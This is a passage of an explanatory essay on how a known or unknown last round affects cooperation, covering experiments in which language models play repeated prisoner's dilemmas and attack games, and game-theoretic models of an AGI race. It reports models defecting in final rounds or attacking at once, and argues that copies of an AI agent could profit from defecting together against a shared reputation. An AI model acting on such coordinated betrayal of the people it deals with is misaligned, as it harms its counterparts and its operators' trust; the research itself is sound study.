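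Fearon argues that the model helps explain the early Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union expected to deal with each other for a long time, which should have made arms control easier to enforce once they could monitor each other. But in 1955 US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this advantage for little in return. Fearon takes this as evidence that Dulles was holding out for better terms. Monitoring problems also discouraged serious negotiations in the 1950s, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of a long future.

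Fearon acknowledges that leaders' patience is hard to measure, so he relies on a rough comparison. Border disputes and civil wars, where a settlement may last for generations, often lead to long stalemates. States usually agree much faster on short-term matters, such as a joint effort to stabilise a currency.

In the model, too, states reach agreement sooner on average when the benefits will last for less time. Rivals might therefore find a temporary agreement easier to negotiate than a permanent one. If they know exactly when the agreement will expire, they could face the last-round problem again, but Fearon considers this a minor concern because a small doubt about the date can prevent it.

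## How AI models behave when the last round is known or unknown

Backward induction assumes that players reason well and expect each other to do the same. Most people fall short of this, but AI systems might come closer. To find out, researchers have had large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, play repeated games. The researchers describe the game in writing, ask for a move, report the result and ask again. They can make a known last round unknown by changing one sentence of the description.

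### When models know the chance of stopping

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models in tournaments against classic strategies such as tit for tat and grim trigger. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the instructions gave the chance that a match would end after each round. The table shows how often two of the models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, cooperated.

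| Chance of stopping after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Cooperation can be an equilibrium in the first two cases but not in the third, where the chance of another round is only 25%. Gemini's switch to defection is what the theory predicts for selfish players. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and did badly as a result. Each tournament had several phases, and strategies that scored well got more places in the next phase. By the end of the harshest tournament, Gemini held 16 of the 24 places and GPT-4o mini had none.

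GPT-4o mini's rise to 96% cooperation may reflect short matches rather than greater generosity. With a 75% chance of stopping after each round, matches lasted 1.3 rounds on average, so it rarely had a defection to respond to. After a round of mutual cooperation, it cooperated at least 99% of the time in all three tournaments.

The models also had to explain their moves. In a sample of these explanations, Google's models mentioned how long the game might last about 95% of the time, and OpenAI's about 76%. But in one case, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance that the game would end and still cooperated to build trust. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the small drop from 85% to 77% is weak evidence, but the drop to 2% is hard to explain by chance.

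Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked models for their whole strategies instead of watching them play matches. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each model chose a move for the first round and for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, 50 times per situation. The stopping probability was 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5.

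Claude and Llama played the same way regardless of how likely the game was to stop. Llama followed grim trigger at all four stopping probabilities, and Claude cooperated unless the other player had just exploited it. As stopping became more likely, Gemini cooperated less in the first round and after mutual cooperation, while GPT-5 became less likely to resume cooperation after defecting. GPT-4o's choices varied without a clear trend.

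Llama's grim trigger ignored the probability of another round but was still an equilibrium throughout, because that probability never fell below the 0.5 threshold for these payoffs. Claude's strategy was not an equilibrium because it forgives too easily. An opponent that always defects against it alternates between earning 5 points and 1. This averages 3 points a round, the same as cooperation, but the larger payoff comes first. If the game has a 50% chance of stopping after each round, that opponent expects about 7.3 points, compared with 6 from cooperating.

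*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports a third experiment, in which four players could contribute tokens to a shared pot. Each player received 20 tokens a round, and every token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player. A player who contributed a token therefore lost 0.6 tokens, while the group as a whole received 1.6. One version of the game lasted exactly ten rounds, and the other had an 80% chance of continuing after each round.

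Teo tested several sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of models from Alibaba. Only the instruction-trained version of the largest model gave more when the ending was random, 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more. A preference for longer games can't explain this, because the game with a random ending would last only five rounds on average. But when the instructions announced the final round, the same model still gave its usual amount in almost every setting. Teo concludes that the model had learned to associate open-ended games with more cooperation and was not working out what a last round implies.

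### When models know which round is last

Pal and colleagues also had the five models play ten-round games against each other and against copies of themselves. When the instructions specified "at least" ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When they specified "exactly" ten, four of the models still cooperated throughout, but GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game and never earlier.

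GPT-5 took only the first step of unravelling, defecting in the last round but not earlier. This was sensible against the other four models, because none of them would defect first. Against a copy of itself, however, it would have earned more by defecting from round 9.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) studied the same question on a much larger scale, with 25 models from seven developers. The endgame analysis covers 7,668 ten-round sequences from ten games, four of them versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The instructions gave the total number of rounds and the current round number. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated.

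| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | under 1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 may have played the last round like any other, using something like tit for tat. Its opponents all had fixed strategies, some of which always defect. Over the whole game, it cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and about 5% of the time after its opponent had defected. If it kept to those rates in round 10, a 57% cooperation rate in that round would mean that about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round 9. The 57% would then mostly reflect how many opponents were still cooperating.

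Gemini 3 Pro did the opposite, cooperating in more than half of its games up to round 9 and in none of them in round 10. Affonso compares this to the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues described. A simpler possible explanation is that cooperating until the last round and then defecting is the best reply to a fixed opponent such as tit for tat. Affonso tested the nine most advanced models only against fixed strategies, and only once per combination of game and opponent, so the results can't show whether two copies of Gemini 3 Pro would start defecting earlier against each other.

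The figures also combine games with different incentives. In two of the ten games, one about sharing a limited resource and one about avoiding a crowded bar, a selfish player can do better by showing restraint, even in the last round.

### When an attack ends the game

In these games, a player who is betrayed before the last round can still retaliate. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, removed that possibility by ending the game after any attack. In each period, two copies of the same model chose between attacking and doing nothing. The instructions ranked the outcomes without giving numbers. Attacking alone was best, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacked.

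In one version, the models were told that the game would last exactly ten periods. In another, they were told only that the number of periods was unknown, although the program always stopped after ten. A third version also left the number unknown but let the two copies exchange public messages. Each model played 20 games of each version. The table shows how many ended in an attack.

| Model | Unknown number of periods | Unknown number, with messages | Exactly ten periods |
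|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 90% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 30% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All four | 65% | 42.5% | 100% |

Hiding the ending reduced attacks from 100% to 65%, but Claude Sonnet accounted for 20 of the 28 games that stayed peaceful. The differences for GPT-5 and Gemini were one and two games out of 20, which could easily be chance.

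An unknown ending also did little to stop the other models from attacking at the start. Of the 52 attacks, 51 came in the first period, and only one of the 29 games that continued past it ended in an attack. In 25 of the 52 cases, one copy of a model attacked while the other, given the same instructions, did nothing, so a model could not rely on its copy to make the same choice.

GPT-5 justified attacking at once as a way to avoid the worst outcome, a clear example of strategic uncertainty. It is impossible to say whether that was a mistake, because Chupilkin gave the models no stopping probability. If each peaceful period were worth 3 points, and an attack on a peaceful rival earned 5 points but ended all later payoffs, mutual restraint would be an equilibrium whenever the chance of another period was at least 40%. Models told only that the number of periods was "unknown" could assume a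 chance above or below 40%.

When the models knew there were ten periods, 60 of the 80 games ended in the first. The other 20 stayed peaceful for almost seven periods on average, and only one lasted until the tenth. Knowing the end date therefore mostly led to immediate attacks, as full backward induction predicts, and much less often to the late betrayals common among people.

Some models also guessed when the game would end, although they had not been told. In a version with three agents and an unknown number of periods, Claude Sonnet described period 10 as a "natural focal point" for defecting together. The guess happened to be right, but nothing in the instructions supported it. Students make a similar guess when they gamble on when a random game will stop.

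GPT-5 cooperated throughout Pal and colleagues' games of at least ten rounds, but attacked in 19 of Chupilkin's 20 games with an unknown ending. One likely reason is that a defection in Pal and colleagues' games took a few points from the other player, who could respond in the next round, while an attack in Chupilkin's ended the game. Pal and colleagues also called the two moves "L" and "R", while Chupilkin's games used the word "attack", which may itself affect how a model behaves.

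### Why some models cooperate in a last round

A model doesn't need a long chain of reasoning to defect in a known last round, so one that cooperates there either has overlooked something or is pursuing a goal besides its own score.

Affonso favours the second explanation for Claude. When explaining their moves, Anthropic's models mention fairness and mutual benefit two to three times as often as other companies' models do, even in the final round. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training, which uses a written set of principles, may have made cooperation a goal in its own right, but concedes that the models may not apply backward induction to these decisions. The models' explanations can't show which account is right, because a model that has learned to talk about fairness might do so whatever the real reason for its choice.

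In other tests, Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to the instructions, and Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to defecting almost all the time. This suggests that their usual cooperation depends on how they interpret the task. The game had no known last round, and always defecting against tit for tat or grim trigger usually earns fewer points than cooperating. The models seem to have associated selfish wording with defection without checking whether defecting would earn more points.

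In Chupilkin's games between two copies of Claude Sonnet, all of the ten-period games ended in an attack, and none of the games with an unknown number of periods did. These results count against both simple explanations, that the model can't use information about the ending and that it is committed to restraint whatever the ending. Chupilkin's game was different from Affonso's, and the model may have been a different version of Sonnet, but a settled disposition should carry over better from one game to another.

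If models cooperate in the last round because of an oversight, later models that reason better may stop cooperating, whereas a real preference for cooperation could survive. Results from newer models don't point clearly either way so far. Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in the last round 59% of the time, up from 32% for Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro never did, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had cooperated in every last round that Pal and colleagues gave it. A more direct test would be to ask a model which move earns more in the last round and then let it choose.

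### How much depends on the experiment

Language models are trained on text that includes decades of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, often with these same payoffs. In Chupilkin's ten-period game, Gemini's response named backward induction as its method and worked from period 10 to period 1. This could be reasoning, or a textbook answer prompted by the phrase "exactly 10 periods". Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorised answers are of limited use when the chance of stopping varies and the opponents include other language models. Teo's results suggest that smaller models do rely on memorised answers, but Teo accepts that larger models, such as those that defected in Affonso's last rounds, may be capable of backward induction.

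A model that depends on familiar wording might behave quite differently in a real negotiation, where nobody announces the number of rounds. Even small changes to a prompt can matter. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five models defect almost constantly, and "Be a saint" made four of them cooperate unconditionally. Mentioning a stopping probability, however low, made Llama less forgiving. According to Pal and colleagues, Akata and colleagues (2025) found a far stronger reaction in an earlier model, GPT-4, which defected in every round once it knew there was even a very small chance of the game ending. The theory recommends the opposite, and the later GPT-4o did not behave this way.

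Experimenters can also misdescribe what the models knew. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) correct such an error of their own in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. Their prisoner's dilemma always lasted 15 rounds, but the models saw only the current round number, not the total. In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, they judged the models against constant defection, the prediction for a game with a known last round. In the corrected data, the models cooperated about 90% of the time or more through round 15. This is compatible with ordinary conditional cooperation because the ending was hidden, though it would be a striking departure from backward induction if the models had known the last round.

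The same audit found that a limit on answer length had caused some models to return nothing, and that the software had replaced the missing answers with fixed moves. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had to discard their profile of one model, Kimi K2, for this reason. An experiment on last rounds is especially vulnerable to such errors because it may rest on a single move per game, and a move filled in by the software looks the same in the data as one the model chose.

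Results also change from one generation of models to the next. Affonso found that overall cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3. These comparisons are reasonably fair because the models all faced a similar range of opponents. Comparing them with the most advanced models is harder, because those models' opponents cooperated more often. The newest models in the study included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three developers have since released more capable models, which may not behave the same way, given how much cooperation changed between earlier generations.

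The size of the payoffs can also affect how much language models cooperate, although in theory multiplying every payoff by the same number changes nothing. Affonso cites *More at stake* (2026) as evidence of this effect. Huynh and colleagues (2025), whose work Pal and colleagues review, had models play games of exactly ten rounds and found that the models' strategies depended on the size of the payoffs and on whether the instructions were in English or Vietnamese.

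When Pal and colleagues raised the cost of cooperating while keeping its benefit the same, GPT-5 moved steadily towards constant defection. Claude kept the same strategy until the cost equalled the benefit. All rounds within a game had the same payoffs, both in this test and in the games with an announced last round, so neither shows what a model would do if the last round were worth a hundred times as much as the others.

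## Does an unknown date restrain rivals over advanced AI?

On one view, companies and governments have to protect their reputations because they don't know when, or whether, a decisive encounter over advanced AI will come, and they may have to deal with each other for many more years. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) comes closest to a formal version of this argument. In its model, two countries can keep each other from rushing to build AGI if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and restraint brings large benefits in the meantime.

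The opposing view is that the race is a single round. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a post on a personal website, contrasts the race with overfishing. Fishing nations deal with each other repeatedly, can punish cheats and can see the stock shrinking. In the most pessimistic models of the AGI race, whoever reaches AGI first locks in the lead, so there are no later rounds. A milder version is that there will be many rounds but rivals will see the last one coming. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, predicts a sprint once a lagging country learns that its rival is nearly ready.

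There may also be no decisive moment. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AGI won't give anyone a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, which could use decoys or disconnect its systems from networks. The loser of any one encounter could then still retaliate, so the earlier results on long relationships would apply, including the finding that people often fail to cooperate in them. If there is a decisive moment, whether an unknown date restrains rivals depends largely on how the race ends, and models of AI races make very different assumptions about that.

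### A race that may end in any round

Abraham and colleagues begin with a single decision. Each of two countries chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them develops AGI. Accelerating alone improves a country's chance of being first, but if either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall to reflect the greater risk of disaster.

Suppose that being first is worth 100 points and being second 20, that a country accelerating alone has a 75% chance of being first, and that the shared cost is 10. Each country expects 60 points if neither accelerates and 50 if both do. If only one does, it expects 70 and the other expects 30. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because accelerating alone adds 20 points to a country's expected prize, which is more than the shared cost. If the shared cost were 30, a country accelerating alone would expect only 50 points,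 less than the 60 it would expect if neither accelerated. Mutual restraint would then be an equilibrium even if both countries knew the encounter was their last, but so would mutual acceleration.

In the repeated version, AGI arrives in each round with a fixed chance *q*, and the game then ends. Until then, the countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI progress. They choose their pace before they know whether AGI will arrive in that round. Let *G* be the amount that accelerating alone adds to a country's expected prize. With a shared cost of 10 and interim returns of 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the usual prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger can sustain restraint if

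10 + 2(1 − *q*)/*q* ≥ *qG* + 4(1 − *q*).

The left side is the value of steady restraint compared with a race that both countries join at once, and the right side is the value of a one-round head start in that race.

| Gain in expected prize from accelerating alone (*G*) | Highest chance of arrival per round at which restraint can last |
|---|---|
| 20 | 50% |
| 200 | 11% |
| 2,000 | 3% |

In the earlier model, where nobody could recognise the decisive round, the size of the stakes cancelled out. It matters here because one country wins the prize whether or not they race. If both hold back in the decisive round, they avoid only the losses that racing causes them both, so a bigger prize makes cheating more tempting without giving either country more to lose. An unknown date therefore restrains rivals much less if the decisive round only settles who gets the prize than if it could also destroy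 most of it.

Abraham and colleagues assume that the chance of AGI arriving never changes, though they note that it may rise as research accumulates and leave that case to future work. Both countries might be sure that, from some known date, AGI will be so close that they will both race whatever has happened before. If so, and if *G* exceeds the shared cost, restraint would unravel from that date back to the present.

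### When waiting lets the other side go first

Tan's model ends as soon as one country deploys AGI. That country pays the cost of deployment and, if the system is safe, takes most or all of the prize. If the system is unsafe, both countries suffer the same disaster.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 points, deployment costs 10, the system has a 60% chance of being safe, and a disaster costs each country 200. The country that deploys first expects

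0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 − 10 = −30.

The other gets no prize and expects −80. So each would rather go first, even though going first loses 30 points on average. Tan calls this the "suicide region". Making the disaster ten times worse would not change the choice, because it would lower both payoffs equally. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that does not attack can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

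The loss from a disaster cancels out only because Tan compares going first with letting the rival deploy an equally risky system at the same moment. Suppose instead that both countries could wait until their systems were 90% safe, and would then have an equal chance of going first. If both waited, each could expect 20 points, ignoring any loss from delay. Waiting is better than deploying now if there is more than a 50% chance that the rival will wait too. If a disaster means losing 2,000 points instead of 200, a chance of about 8% is enough. Fear of disaster can therefore restrain countries that have some reason to trust each other, and a record of past restraint might give them one.

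The same fear can have the opposite effect on a country that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If it puts its own chance of success 10 percentage points above its rival's, going first is worth an extra 20 points when a disaster means losing 200, and an extra 200 points when it means losing 2,000. Tan concludes that the countries most worried about catastrophe may race the hardest.

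Tan also considers what would happen if each side could monitor the other. Proof that a rival is years from being able to deploy would let a country take its time. But once the rival gets close, the same monitoring shows that the end is near, and the lagging country may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a retitled version of the paper, keeps this prediction and adds that countries will deploy too early even if they fully account for the harm a disaster would do to them, because they ignore the equal harm to their rival.

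The prize also drives much of the danger in other models. In an example from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a racing lab slows down only if waiting brings a return of at least 8.3% a month. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from the lab's disregard for the risk it imposes on others, and 7.5 from the contest to win. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a large chance of victory. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that above a certain market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

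### Why more rounds may not help

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each side sabotages the other. Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and finds that each strengthens the incentive to compete.

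The result for repetition is surprising, because repeating an unchanged prisoner's dilemma can't make cooperation harder than in a single round. Repetition can make cooperation harder if success in one round makes a side stronger in later rounds, as it could with wonder weapons. In the last version of the model, Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and finds that they could give both countries a reason to cooperate.

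### Races with no finishing line

Some models have no prize for finishing first. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe two firms that can change their pace of development at any time. Each firm's profits rise with its own capabilities and fall with its rival's. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The ending is random, as in the coin-toss game, but the firms' choices affect how soon it comes.

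Fudenberg and Koh compare constant racing with a strategy they call pacing. Under pacing, firms that are level with each other race until they reach the safe limit set by safety research, then advance only as fast as that limit rises. If one firm pulls ahead, the laggard races to catch up, while the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond the safe limit and waits. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint pacing is not. At intermediate risk, both strategies are equilibria, and at high risk, pacing is but racing is not.

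For example, suppose two evenly matched firms would each increase their profits by 10% a year if both raced, and that safety research advances at half their top speed. Pacing themselves to match it would lower each firm's profit growth by 5 percentage points a year. If the risk of disaster is the same however far they exceed that safe speed, both gain from pacing when the risk is above 5% a year. Pacing may still not be an equilibrium at a 5% risk, because a firm that gets ahead also takes profits from its rival.

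These strategies depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the state of safety research, so firms don't need to remember how anyone behaved. Firms that fear disaster enough can restrain themselves without caring about their reputations. Fudenberg and Koh also show that the threat of racing later can give firms a reason to pace themselves now, which is closer to the reputational argument.

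*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) covers the case in which a firm that stops can never restart. The risk comes from developing the technology, as if disaster would strike at some unknown level of capability. Beyond a certain point, a firm whose rival has stopped would rather stop too. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, backward induction helps them stop at this point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and do the same, so the firms do not develop the technology any further in any equilibrium.

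If news of a stop travels slowly, it may reach the rival too late for it to respond, and racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium. But faster monitoring doesn't always help, because when firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, it can tempt each to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

A threat to resume racing can also support a bargain between unequal rivals. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They explain that this can work when a promise of payment would not be credible, because the shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its word. When the rewards of winning are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. A plausible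 reason is that a laggard far behind poses little threat, while one that is almost level has too good a chance of winning to give up.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Uncertainty about who will win gives rivals a different reason to cooperate. Forethought gives the example of two powers that each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one will eventually control 10,000 units and the other 1, but a deal would give each of them 5,000.

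Suppose both powers value every tenfold increase in resources equally. At even odds, each then values the gamble only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, so almost any division is better than no deal. The gain from a deal is smaller at other odds.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite would accept | Least the other side would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 |
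| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 |

At even odds, the two sides have about 9,800 units to bargain over beyond the minimum each would accept, but fewer than 900 when the favourite has a 99% chance of winning. The favourite would reject an equal split once its chance of winning exceeds about 92%. Forethought concludes that both powers should prefer an early deal, because waiting reduces the gain they can expect from one.

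The argument depends on the powers disliking risk. A power that cared only about the average number of units would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units and have no reason to accept 5,000. To accept the deal, a power would also have to trust its rival to keep it. Forethought accepts that reputational damage hardly matters to a power that can gain a decisive advantage by breaking its word.

One solution Forethought considers is avoiding a decisive encounter. The two sides would grow in proportion to each other, watch each other closely and retaliate against small violations, so that no single betrayal could settle the contest. This would turn the agreement back into a repeated game, but only if each side could see the other's capabilities and both cared enough about later rounds. Forethought compares the idea to Cold War arms treaties and warns that it might be too fragile if a new technology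 suddenly let one side pull far ahead.

### What rivals can see

Secrecy can make cooperation easier by hiding which round is last, but it can also make it harder by hiding cheating. AI companies' internal models may be well ahead of the ones they release. When Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a capability and deploying it, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

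Governments have a similar problem. In the collection on the AGI race, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military uses of AI often look the same, so inspectors would need access to economic and military secrets. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a country might attack because it fears its rival will soon be capable of a decisive first strike, even if such a strike is impossible.

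The contributors disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI when nobody knows what anyone else can do, and suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies that speed leads companies and countries to neglect safety. Transparency matters more than speed for restraint based on reputation, because no one can punish a violation they don't notice.

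A side that notices a bid for dominance early enough might be able to punish it before losing. This is the idea behind "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, in which states would sabotage any rival that tried to gain sole control of advanced AI. But Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out effectively without nuclear weapons.

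All rivals can see published forecasts. Brundage forecast in 2025 that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. That forecast is about a capability, not about when or whether a decisive encounter will follow. Still, rivals who treat such a date as the likely end, and know that the others do too, are in much the same position as players who have received a public warning.

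Forecasts also change, and if the expected date keeps moving, rivals can't easily identify a last round from which to start backward induction. But the chance of an ending can still be high, and each revision that brings the date closer can weaken every rival's restraint at once. If a forecast date passes and nothing happens, some rivals may conclude that the danger was exaggerated and others that the end is overdue.

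The effect of a forecast depends on how quickly rivals can respond to each other. Suppose everyone agrees that there is an even chance of AGI within three years, with the same risk every month. That is a 21% chance per year, or 1.9% per month. In Abraham and colleagues' model, with *G* at 200, rivals who need a year to detect cheating value a head start at about 44 points and restraint at 18, so they race. If they can respond within a month, and monthly interim returns are a twelfth of the yearly ones, a head start is worth about 4 points and restraint about 19, so they can sustain restraint under the same forecast.

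### What company leaders have said and done

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis replied "I think so". Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world but said that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

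In September, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon expressed support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. In an open letter, more than 1,300 computer scientists also asked the US government to back international work on the necessary tools.

Companies have also acted in ways that suggest a race. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on AGI safety, after both of the team's leaders resigned. In 2025, Sergey Brin urged Google's AI staff to work 60 hours a week to win the race to AGI.

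The calls for a slowdown do not clearly show that an unknown date restrains rivals. Companies may expect to need each other's trust for years, but their leaders may instead fear a disaster that would harm everyone, which could justify a mutual slowdown even in a single encounter. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. A leader who expects no agreement also risks little by asking for one. Brin's demand is just as ambiguous, since ordinary commercial rivalry could explain it without any belief in a decisive finish.

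To isolate the effect of the horizon, researchers would need to compare companies that disagreed about how long the race would last but agreed about its dangers, its rewards and their rivals' intentions. News about AI tends to change all of these beliefs together. A breakthrough may make the end seem closer, the rewards larger and a disaster more likely, so a company that slowed down afterwards might be responding to any of these changes. Dal Bó varied the horizon alone in the laboratory, which researchers cannot do with AI companies.

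### If the players are AI agents

Companies and governments usually outlast the people who run them, so a good reputation keeps its value when a leader leaves. An AI agent that negotiates for one of them may last only until the next version replaces it. Suppose the operator has a 95% chance of dealing with the same rival again, but a 50% chance of replacing the agent before then. An agent that cared only about its own later dealings would have a continuation probability of 0.475, just below the 0.5 needed for cooperation with the usual payoffs. If it acted for its operator, and its successor inherited its record, the continuation probability would be 0.95.

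A replacement date can also create a known last round. If an agent cared only about itself and everyone knew when its successor would take over, its rivals could work backwards from that date. The operator could avoid this by giving agents goals that extend past their replacement, but rivals would have to believe it had done so.

Copying an agent can make the threat of punishment strong enough to deter one copy from defecting alone, but not all the copies from defecting together. Suppose ten copies each deal with a different partner, with a 40% chance of another round. In one relationship, defecting gains 2 points and loses an expected 1.3, so the threat is too weak. If all ten partners share information and would punish every copy for one copy's defection, the group still gains 2 points from a single defection but loses about 13, so no copy should defect alone. If all ten defect together,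 however, they gain 20 points and lose the same 13.

A shared reputation can therefore prevent isolated betrayals without preventing a coordinated one. It also depends on copies behaving alike, and in Chupilkin's games they often didn't.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) offers some evidence on how AI models behave in a race with an unknown end. Two companies choose between safe development, which moves a company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moves it forward 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. Unsafe choices add to a company's own risk of losing everything at the end. The paper reports that the most advanced language models followed more extreme policies than people did. But in this game each company bears only its own risk, so the result doesn't show how models would treat a danger they shared with their rivals.

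AI could also make promises credible even when no future rounds remain. Forethought suggests that rivals might build AI systems that enforce an agreement even against their builders' interests. Such a system could keep its side of the bargain in a round that everyone knew was the last. Each rival would first need proof that the other's system worked as promised and that its owner could not switch it off or replace it.
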